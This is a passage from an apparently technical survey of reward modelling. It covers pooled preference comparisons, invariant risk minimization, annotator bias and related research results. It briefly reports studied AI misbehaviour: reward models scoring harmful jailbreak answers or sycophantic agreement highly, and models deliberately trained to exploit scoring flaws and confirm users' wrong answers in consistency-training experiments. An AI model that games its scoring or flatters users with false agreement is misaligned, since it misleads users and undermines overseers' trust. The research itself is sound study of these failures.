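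This happens because each objective appears with only one type of prompt, so the data contain no evidence about how to apply it to the other type. The helpfulness output was trained only on replies to ordinary requests. Judges of helpfulness might prefer the fuller answer to any request, or they might prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous, and the training data fit both possibilities equally well. A different architecture can change which preference the model learns, but it can't provide the missing evidence about which is right. The adversarial method may even do slight harm here, because hiding the objective also hides the type of request, which can affect what makes a good answer. The small margin over 50% may come from qualities that both objectives reward, such as coherence.

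### What pooled comparisons add up to

The training data for these models at least recorded each annotator's objective, which ordinary datasets rarely do. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's objective, identity or income. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, which has to combine conflicting judgments into one score, ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of judgments that favor it over the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and a model that can give each answer any reward.

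Suppose 100 tenants compare three replies to a question about a damp wall. The values below come from a proof in the paper, with the housing details added.

| Reply | Value to 60 tenants | Value to 30 tenants | Value to 10 tenants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: instructions for a do-it-yourself repair | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B: a repair visit next month | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C: a stock acknowledgement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

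A beats B by 60 votes to 40 and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 90 to 10. If a reply compared with itself counts as half a win, the Borda counts are:

- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- C: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33

The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A wins both of its direct comparisons and has the highest average value. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives rewards of about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that 54% of tenants prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

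The outcome also depends on which replies the developer happens to include. A wins if C is left out. A also leads B, by 0.54 to 0.52, if C stays and two near-copies of A are added. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that near-copies are common when a language model generates the candidates. The learned reward may then partly reflect how many ways the model phrased the same answer. Giving less weight to answers that resemble others can fix this, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

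Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which changes the rule again. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model then ranks answers by the number of pairwise contests they win, so A would come first. A developer could defend either result. A is worthless to 40 of the tenants, and an association that has to serve everyone might reasonably prefer B. But the choice between A and B depends on a data-processing step that few people would recognize as a decision about values.

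Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, so they can fail to meet even the most basic guarantee, that an answer every judge prefers will rank higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every judge prefers the first.

Pooling also affects safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained models to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. The range is wide where the two objectives conflict, so scoring answers by the bottom of their range penalizes those that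 are helpful but harmful. The best version cut the rate from 25% to 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both.

A simpler version, which predicts a mean and a variance, cut the rate to 20%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone don't fully determine the means and variances in such a model. Its solution is to collect two rough labels for each answer, one for whether the answer clears a lower threshold of quality and one for whether it clears a higher threshold.

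### Different populations with the same votes

Hidden context can make it impossible to learn which answer is better on average. In another proof, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations in which everyone values answer A at 0. In the first, half the judges value B at 3 and the other half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, the values are 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so no method that uses only the votes can determine which answer has the higher average value. But the paper also proves that if opinions vary independently and to the same extent for every answer, a model trained on pooled comparisons normally ranks answers by average value. Problems arise when some answers are more divisive than others.

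For the same reason, a majority with a mild preference can outweigh a minority that objects strongly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people value one answer at 1 and a second at 0.5. The other 10% find the first answer offensive and value it at −10, but also value the second at 0.5. The offensive answer has a lower average value, −0.1 against 0.5, yet training on pooled comparisons favors it.

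Collecting more than one forced choice from each person can recover some of the missing information. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous choices between two answers reveal only the overall split, not whether people have lasting differences or whether some had no preference and were forced to choose. Finding out both requires asking the same person the same question again, which gives evidence of lasting differences, and letting people abstain, which reveals the forced choices. Halpern and colleagues report that even two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out the population's mix of preferences, under mild assumptions about the form of those preferences.

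### Disagreement that no reward function can represent

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of judges rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds preference means a difference in reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would add up to 2.08, but they have to add up to zero because the cycle ends at the answer where it began. The best-fitting reward function gives all three answers the same reward, just as it would if nobody had any preference.

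Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle like this to study how a reward model's features affect the result. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the model has to give them equal rewards, whatever the judges prefer. Richer features remove this limitation, but the model then has to fit the whole cycle. The paper proves that a reward model's excess error, measured against the best possible prediction of the votes, is exactly the sum of an embedding loss, from distinctions the features miss, and an agreement cost, from votes the single reward fails to reproduce.

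The team tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations. Richer features reduced the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and the total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. A representation that contains a coarser one can always reproduce it by giving equal rewards to the answers that the coarser one merges, so a perfectly fitted model can't do worse with more features. The optimum at an intermediate size must therefore have some other cause, such as imperfect fitting. The split into two terms still holds, and it suggests that as reward models get better at reading text, more of their remaining error will come from disagreement among judges.

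Some training methods don't use a single reward. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the mixture of answers that does best against any alternative in pairwise votes. In the three-way cycle above, a model trained this way would give each answer a third of the time.

### Collecting comparisons that separate the qualities

Developers can try to remove known spurious features, such as length, from a reward model, but the problem extends to features that nobody has identified. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for changing how developers collect data. A developer could generate pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as equally complete answers of different lengths, and balance these pairs across groups of annotators.

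Collecting more answers from existing models may not provide enough variety. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that even answers from several models were too similar to reveal people's preferences along two of the main dimensions on which values vary around the world. It proposes sampling answers so that including one makes similar ones less likely to be included.

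Annotators could also explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) considers comparisons in which size and colour always go together, as danger and alarm do in the housing records. A short written reason that mentions size is evidence that the annotator chose by size, and the paper proposes a training method that uses such reasons. A note that the dispatcher chose the live wire "because it could kill someone" would likewise point to danger rather than alarm, without any new pairs.

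## Coloured digits and invariant risk minimization

Data from several sources can help separate two qualities that usually occur together, if the link between them is stronger in some sources than in others. Suppose the housing association takes repair requests by phone and through a web form. The more dangerous fault comes with the more alarmed message 90% of the time by phone, but only 70% of the time on the form. If the dispatcher prioritizes the more dangerous fault, danger will predict the choices equally well in both sources, while alarm will predict them better by phone. This difference suggests that alarm is the spurious feature.

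Invariant risk minimization is a training method that looks for clues of this kind. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced it with an experiment on coloured digits that became the standard example. They call each source of data an environment, which here means a source in which some correlations differ from those in other sources. (In the theorems on reward functions, the same word meant the world in which an agent acts.)

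### The experiment

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The team labelled the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and 5 to 9 as class 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even perfect digit recognition can match only 75% of the labels. They then coloured the images red for class 1 and green for class 0, with a share of exceptions that differed between environments.

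| Environment | Labels that match the digit's shape | Labels that match the colour |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, pools the training data and minimizes the average error. The table compares it with the new method and with predictors that cannot use colour.

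| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal predictor that ignores colour (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training minimized average error, as it was designed to, by relying on colour. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, and a rule that uses only colour scores 85% on average. The network scored 87.4%, which is more than any rule could average on fresh images from these environments, so it presumably memorized some examples as well. The only evidence against relying on colour is that its reliability changes between environments, and developers lose that evidence when they shuffle all the images together.

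The example depends on the random flips. The team chose each image's colour after flipping the labels, so colour carries information about the flips that the digit's shape cannot. Without the flips, shape would predict every label, and ordinary training would have encouraged the model to use it. Preference labels are also noisy, as in the helpfulness and harmlessness data of the previous section.

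### One classifier for every environment

The method divides a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. For any given representation, we can ask which classifier would have the lowest error in each environment taken separately. If one classifier is the best in all of them, the predictor is invariant. Among invariant predictors, the method picks the one with the lowest total error:

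minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to *w* having the lowest *R*ₑ of any classifier on top of Φ, for every training environment *e*.

Here *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*. With the usual error measures, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the features. The constraint therefore requires images with the same features to have the same average label in every training environment.

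The next table applies this test to the digits. It gives the share of images labelled 1 for several features the representation might record.

| What the representation records | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The image is red | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| The digit is 5 to 9 and the image is red | 92% | 96% | 25% |
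| The digit is 5 to 9 and the image is green | 43% | 25% | 96% |

Shape passes because the best prediction is 75% in both training environments. Colour fails because the best prediction for a red image is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. A representation that keeps both shape and colour fails for the same reason. A representation that keeps no information also passes, since half of the labels are 1 in every environment, but the method rejects it for its high error.

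The constrained problem is hard to solve, because each constraint contains a minimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. They let Φ output the prediction directly, fix the classifier as multiplication by 1, and penalize the predictor if multiplying by some other number would reduce the error in any environment:

minimize Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)²].

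The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified version of the task that makes the penalty easy to calculate. Label, shape and colour are each +1 or −1, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. If the prediction is *c* × colour, the slope is *c*(*c* − *m*), where *m* is the share of labels that match the colour minus the share that don't. In the two training environments *m* is 0.6 and 0.8, so both slopes are zero only when *c* is zero.

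| Predictor | Slopes in training | Total error in training | Total penalty | Error in test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.07 and −0.07 | 0.51 | 0.0098 × λ | 1.305 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0 and 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

Between these two predictors, the method selects the shape predictor only if λ is above about 24.5. With a smaller λ, it selects the colour predictor, whose higher accuracy outweighs its penalty.

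### How many environments it takes

The digits have one spurious feature and two training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that it matters which of these numbers is larger. They study data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between environments. If the data and the representation are both linear, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than varying features. When the environments don't outnumber the varying features, it uses those features, which even lowers its training error.

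Suppose the images vary in two features, colour and border thickness. Each feature's value is the label (+1 or −1) times a strength, plus random noise.

| Environment | Strength of colour | Strength of border | Strength of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second training environment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Test environment | −3 | −1 | −4 |

Neither feature is invariant by itself, but their sum predicts the label equally well in both training environments, so the method accepts it. In the test environment, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training environment with strengths of 2 and 1 would reveal the problem, because the sum there has a strength of only 3. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the linear case that generally required even more environments, though they observed that two were often enough in practice.

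For nonlinear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that more environments may not help unless they cover nearly all the situations that could arise. In a space with many dimensions, the examples from each training environment lie almost entirely within a ball around their average. A predictor can therefore use only the invariant features inside these balls and behave like the result of ordinary training everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero, and distinguishing it from a truly invariant predictor would take exponentially many examples. But nearly all the examples from a sufficiently different environment fall outside the balls, and the predictor gets almost all of them wrong if the spurious correlations are reversed in that environment.

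The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. As with the danger and alarm values, both predictors fit the training data, so which one the model learns depends on inductive bias.

### What the penalty overlooks

Kamath and colleagues found a problem with the penalty itself. They changed the simplified task so that shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Shape therefore predicts the label better than colour in every environment. They calculated the errors the best solutions would make with unlimited data.

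| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment (colour matches 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original constrained objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalty version, with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

In the test environment, the penalty version does worse than ordinary training and relies more on colour, which the penalty was supposed to discourage. This happens because the penalty only checks whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would help. The faulty predictor is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling the predictions up would correct the second error and worsen the first, so the two effects cancel and the slope is zero. Adding training environments doesn't help in this example if colour matches the label more than 72%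 of the time in each of them.

In experiments with real networks and images, the damage was milder. The penalty version and ordinary training had about the same test error on this harder task, and the penalty version was clearly better on the original task across randomly chosen settings. But when Kamath and colleagues picked the settings by performance in the training environments, as a developer would have to, the model did worse in the test environment than one that always predicts zero. The original experiment avoided this problem by using the test environment to choose settings for the new method.

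The constrained objective also has weaknesses. It is extremely sensitive to sampling error, because two finite samples almost never have exactly the same average labels. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the matching rates in one example by at most half a percentage point, the only strictly invariant predictor left was the useless one that always outputs zero. They also constructed a case with two invariant predictors, where the method chooses the one that does better in training but worse in some unseen environments. But they proved that two environments are almost always enough to find every invariance if the environments differ along a sufficiently smooth scale and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels.

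### Ordinary training as a baseline

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, soon tested it against other methods. Their *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks in all. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Their results on the coloured digits, averaged over runs that each used a different environment as the test, depend heavily on how they chose the settings.

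| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The method has a large advantage only with access to the test environment, which a developer preparing for unknown situations doesn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method of this kind, including ordinary training, assumes some relation between training and test environments that nobody can verify in advance. *ERM++* (2023) reports that a better-tuned version of ordinary training outperformed all the recent methods it was compared with on the same benchmark.

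These results come from images, but the evidence on language is similar. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study in which invariant risk minimization improved little on ordinary training at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly use the original penalty as a baseline or as a component to improve. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that it does not reliably produce invariance, and proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the available environments to compensate for their small number. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite failure, "over-invariance", in which the penalty also removes useful, stable features. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) avoids environment labels, because datasets often lack them and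 the groups an algorithm infers may not match the real ones.

The idea behind the penalty has lasted better than the penalty itself. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of the method's inventors, argues that a statement's stability across environments is a better sign of truth than its probability under the training data, which is what language models learn to estimate.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, apply the idea to language models' internal activations. They look for concept directions, along which a concept such as harmfulness varies. In one task, the model reads harmful and harmless requests in two environments, one with plain requests and the other with requests disguised by role-play or hypothetical framing. During training, the style of a request strongly predicts whether it is harmful, but this link is weaker, absent or reversed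 in the tests.

Karlekar and colleagues' method learns one direction that all environments share, plus a separate correction for each environment. Across their tasks, it measured concepts more accurately under such shifts than ordinary training or invariant risk minimization did. They explain that a direction can fail in a new setting for two reasons. It may have picked up a spurious feature, which an invariance penalty can help remove, or the model may represent the same concept differently in the two settings. In the second case, requiring a single invariant direction discards information about the concept. The 2019 penalty is optional in their method and applies only to the shared direction.

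### Recovering hidden factors

Causal representation learning aims more ambitiously to recover the hidden variables that produced the data and, where possible, the causal relations between them. For repair requests, these variables might include how dangerous the fault is and how alarmed the tenant is, neither of which appears in the text as a number.

Observations can't reveal such variables without further assumptions. If danger *D* and alarm *A* are independent and each follows a bell curve with variance 1, then the mixtures *U* = (*D* + *A*)/√2 and *V* = (*D* − *A*)/√2 are also independent and follow bell curves with variance 1. Any process that produces messages from *D* and *A* has a counterpart that produces the same messages from *U* and *V*, so no number of messages could show which pair is the real one.

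A second environment can help. Suppose that after a storm the variance of danger rises to 4 while that of alarm stays at 1. *D* and *A* are still independent, but *U* and *V* now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. If we assume that the true variables are independent in both environments, we can reject *U* and *V*. The same reasoning rules out every other linear mixture of *D* and *A*.

We could then recover the variables only "up to" certain changes. We would obtain two separate variables without knowing which one is danger, on what scale it runs, or whether high numbers mean more danger or less. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a general result of this kind for neural networks that learn hidden variables. If the distribution of the hidden variables depends in a suitable way on something observed, such as the environment, a learner can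 recover them up to their order and a simple transformation of each one. Lu and colleagues extend the result to hidden variables that depend on one another, and prove that a learner can find which of them directly cause the label. Invariant risk minimization has no such guarantee for nonlinear predictors, but this guarantee requires stronger assumptions, such as that no unobserved factor influences both the hidden variables and the label.

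Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) show in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that 30 earlier results all rely on knowing that something stays the same across certain observations. The table gives four of the main types, with invented examples from the housing association.

| Additional data | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several views | The exact values of some variables | Two neighbours report the same leak, one calmly and one frantically |
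| Interventions | The distribution of the variables that the intervention does not affect | Call handlers calm tenants down before asking about the fault |
| Several labelled environments | The lowest error achievable with the stable variables | Requests by phone and through the web form |
| Several tasks | The variables that the tasks have in common | Ordering repairs and deciding when to evacuate both depend on danger |

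In general, this kind of data separates the stable variables from the rest but not from each other. The danger of the leak is the same in both neighbours' reports, but so are its location and the cost of repairing it. A learner could separate these three from tone and still leave them mixed together, which researchers call recovery up to mixing within a block. Yao and colleagues also point out that what stays the same need not reflect a causal relation, although learning which variables cause which usually requires explicit causal assumptions.

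These results concern what a situation contains, not what a judge values in it. A model could recover danger and alarm perfectly from the three original housing records without learning which of the two the dispatcher cares about.

### What could count as an environment in alignment data

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the scientific question as whether the chosen environments make the invariant predictor identifiable. The definitions in the 2019 paper suggest what identifiability would require of data about values. Developers would have to know which environment each example came from. The features that ought to matter would have to relate to the judge's choice in the same way in every environment, while the relation between spurious features and that choice would have to vary.

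Random halves of a dataset don't qualify as separate environments, because their correlations differ only by sampling error. Data from different sources, such as phone calls and web forms, might qualify, and so might data from different prompt styles, languages or collection periods. Some researchers also treat annotators as environments when they train reward models. But splitting the data by an arbitrary property can create spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation. For example, if the developer separated the requests that the dispatcher handled first from those that had to wait, danger would no longer predict the choice within either group.

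Real differences in policy between environments cause another problem. Suppose one housing office puts dangerous faults first and another puts elderly tenants first. Danger then predicts the choice well in one office and poorly in the other, so invariant risk minimization would treat danger as spurious, even if the developer wants the assistant to follow the first office's policy.

An invariant predictor can, however, keep a bias that all judges share. If dispatchers everywhere give some priority to frantic callers, alarm influences their choices in the same way in every office. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that labels written by people are often stable in this sense, because people produce the label by looking at the input, and that this is one reason ordinary training works so well on such labels. A developer who wants to remove a bias that the judges share may therefore find no evidence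 against it by comparing environments.

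## Treating annotators as separate environments

Preference data rarely divides neatly into sources, but every judgment comes from some annotator, and annotators have different habits. One may like long answers and another bullet points, while both prefer true answers to false ones. If the dataset records who made each judgment, a developer can treat each annotator as an environment and distinguish influences shared by all annotators, which may be part of the intended value, from those that affect only some, which may be personal quirks.

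Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that this works under certain conditions. They assume that a prompt and its answer reflect hidden factors, such as accuracy and tone, and that some of these factors are spurious. One theorem applies when the developer can measure a stand-in for the bias, and the other when no stand-in exists and the developer has to rely on differences between annotators.

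### When the bias has a measured stand-in

If a developer suspects a bias towards long answers, word count can serve as the stand-in. The theorem treats every hidden factor statistically related to word count as spurious, and the aim is to recover the factors independent of it.

This requires two main assumptions. Someone who knew how the hidden factors produced the text must be able to recover them from it. Word count must also affect the spurious factors so thoroughly that any event involving them is more likely at one word count than at another. The learner looks for a representation whose distribution is the same at every word count. Any trace of the spurious factors would make that distribution change with word count, so the representation can contain only the other factors. Two categories of word count, such as "short" and "long", can be enough. The recovered factors may still be mixed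 together, as in the previous section's results on hidden factors.

The definition of "spurious" can exclude too much. Completeness counts as spurious under the theorem because it usually correlates with length. A reward model trained on the remaining factors would ignore part of what makes an answer good.

The experiments test only this theorem. On artificial data, the recovered factors and the true ones predicted each other well, with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The team also used questions in which the user suggests an answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right" usually went with the better answer in training, but the team weakened this link in the tests. In the worst test, the new reward model was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. On shoe reviews, where positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, the worst-case figures were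 60% and 31%.

Separating out the spurious factors explains only some of this improvement. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the recovered factors, including the spurious ones, reached 55%, so most of the gain over 31% seems to come from the new representation as a whole. Dropping the spurious factors added 5 points, but it also cut a measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15.

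### When only the annotators differ

When there is no stand-in, Ng and colleagues assume that each annotator's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, plus noise. In their example, one annotator's score depends on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5. The method tries to recover the factors the two scores share, which are 3 and 4.

The learner never observes the factors directly, so it could mistake a mixture of factors for a single factor. To prevent this, it looks for the description in which annotators use the fewest factors. Suppose some dispatchers at the housing association score requests by danger and alarm, while others use danger and message length. The table shows what happens if the learner mistakes the sum of danger and alarm, *M* = *D* + *A*, for danger.

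| Dispatcher's score | The same score written with *M* | Factors used before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3*D* + *A* | 3*M* − 2*A* | 2 and 2 |
| 3*D* + *L* | 3*M* − 3*A* + *L* | 2 and 3 |

The mixture makes the second dispatcher's score more complicated, so the learner rejects it and keeps danger as a separate factor.

The theorem requires at least as many linearly independent weightings as factors. The five-factor example has two annotators and would need at least five, so it only illustrates the idea. The theorem also assumes a continuous range of possible weightings, which describes an unlimited population of annotators better than a small team. It uses numerical scores, whereas preference datasets mostly record choices. Even when all the assumptions hold, the learner recovers factors 3 and 4 as a pair and may not be able to tell them apart.

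The shared factors are the intended ones only if two further conditions hold. Every annotator must consider every genuine factor, and no spurious factor may influence every annotator. The first condition is demanding because a single annotator who ignores honesty would remove it from the shared factors. Similarly, if only one annotator considers factor 5, whether a repair suits a disabled tenant, the method discards it along with the biases.

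### A bias that every annotator shares

The second condition limits what comparing annotators can achieve. Ng and colleagues point out that if a spurious factor influences every annotator, nothing distinguishes it from a genuine one. The same limit applied to comparing housing offices in the previous section.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a similar limit for pairwise comparisons. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of any answer with a chosen attribute, such as being long. Here are two explanations of the same votes, with invented numbers:

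| Explanation | Biases of three annotators towards long answers | True extra reward for a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is biased | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 0 |
| Long answers are better | −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 1 |

Under both explanations, the annotators perceive a long answer as better by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 respectively, so each vote has the same probability under either one. The votes determine how the annotators' biases differ but not the average bias, and more votes from the same people cannot determine it either.

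Distinguishing examples don't help either when all the judges share a bias. If they all favor frantic callers, they would prefer a frantic report to a calm one even when the faults are equally dangerous, so a reward model would learn their bias as a value. The developer needs another source of information, such as a few judgments from people known to be unbiased.

Ferrara and colleagues tested their correction on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators. They compared it with ordinary direct preference optimization and with group reweighting, which treats each annotator as a group and gives more weight to those whose choices the model fits worst. The table gives the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

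| Training | Average answer length in tokens | Share of the added length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before preference training | 289 | – |
| Direct preference optimization | 385 | 0% |
| Reweighting by annotator | 390 | −6% |
| Correction for a declared length bias, two versions | 341 and 335 | 45% and 51% |

Reweighting fails because annotators generally like long answers, so changing whose votes count most makes little difference. The correction works better because the developer specifies length as the attribute to correct. By default, it assumes that the reference model's answers have the attribute about as often as they should, and Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that this is a normative choice that the votes don't determine. Nobody knows how much of the added length was a bias, since longer answers are sometimes better.

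The correct result is clearer in their other experiment, where simulated annotators favored answers signed with certain names. Ordinary training of the same small model raised the probability of a woman's name from 50% to 96%. Reweighting by group lowered this only to 93%, and the correction lowered it to about 55%.

### Agreement with the user

Annotators may also share a preference for answers that agree with the user, because agreement feels supportive or because they hold the same misconception as the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive.

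The reward can favor correction even when agreement wins a majority in most pairs, because near-unanimous rejection of a few dangerous falsehoods can outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth. The log-odds are about 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth. They average −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

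Shapira and colleagues then measured public reward models on questions where the user expresses a false belief. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Balancing a dataset between political sides would not solve this problem, because the bias favors whichever side the user takes.

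Some biases in reward models come from the base model rather than the annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences in values between public reward models built on different base models. Comparing annotators would not reveal such a bias, because the same base model processes every annotator's judgments.

### Splitting the reward model's representation

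In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose CausalRM, a method that doesn't require developers to name the spurious features. It divides the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into "causal" and "non-causal" parts. Only the causal part determines the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it holds. An adversarial network, like the one Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used, is meant to keep information about the annotators' choices out of the non-causal part.

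On the dialogue data it was trained on, CausalRM predicted 72.3% of held-out choices, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary reward model. On other dialogue datasets, CausalRM predicted 62.3% and the ordinary model 59.7%. In mathematics, CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with answer length.

The team also tested a phrase that signals compliance, "Sure, here is the response:". They added it to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of each in the test data. CausalRM's accuracy on the original dialogue tasks fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary reward model.

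This robustness is hard to explain from CausalRM's design. If the team added the phrase independently to each answer, the phrase alone would predict about 80% of the training choices, more than CausalRM predicted from unaltered answers. CausalRM puts whatever predicts the choices into the causal part, so the phrase should have ended up there. Some inductive bias of the method or the starting model presumably kept it out, but might not keep out another spurious feature. A bias that all annotators share also predicts their choices, so nothing in the design would remove it.

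### Rewriting answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Crome, that changes the training data instead. A language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Pairing each rewrite with its original gives a new comparison with a known winner.

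Crome also takes pairs of answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For example, two replies about a damp wall are equally useless to someone asking about a parking permit, even if one is longer. Training then penalizes a reward model that scores the longer reply higher, even though nobody has named length as a spurious feature.

RewardBench is a standard test of how well reward models rank answers. The table gives the average accuracy of models based on Gemma-2-9B.

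| Training data | Model that compares two answers directly | Bradley-Terry reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| Earlier method of adding comparisons (RRM) | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 85.5% |

The largest gains were in safety, where the direct-comparison model improved from 77.5% to 87.1%. These results can't be ranked against CausalRM's because the two teams used different models and tests.

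Crome can counteract a bias that all annotators share, because its new labels don't come from them. But it depends on the language model naming the right qualities. If the language model lists agreement with the user as a quality, its rewrites will train the reward model to favor agreement. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that changing a genuine quality doesn't change the spurious features, but Srivastava and colleagues note that making an answer clearer may also change its length. They use tie labels to address this in practice.

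### Whether consistency improves a value

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines how reward models can reverse a preference when the wording of the answers changes but their meaning doesn't. Training any model to respond consistently to such changes may therefore seem safe. Consistency training does this for language models, usually with their own answers as targets, so it needs few human labels.

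Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions of consistency training on open models that they had first trained to misbehave in one of four ways. In one version, the model answers a plain question and then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion. Another version matches the model's internal activations, instead of its answers, on the two prompts. The table gives the share of runs across all seven versions in which the misbehaviour became less common, and the average change in its rate for the two versions described here.

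| Misbehaviour | Runs with less of it | Change when matching answers | Change when matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow examples, such as risky financial advice | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Relying on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
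| Confirming users' wrong answers to mathematics problems | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

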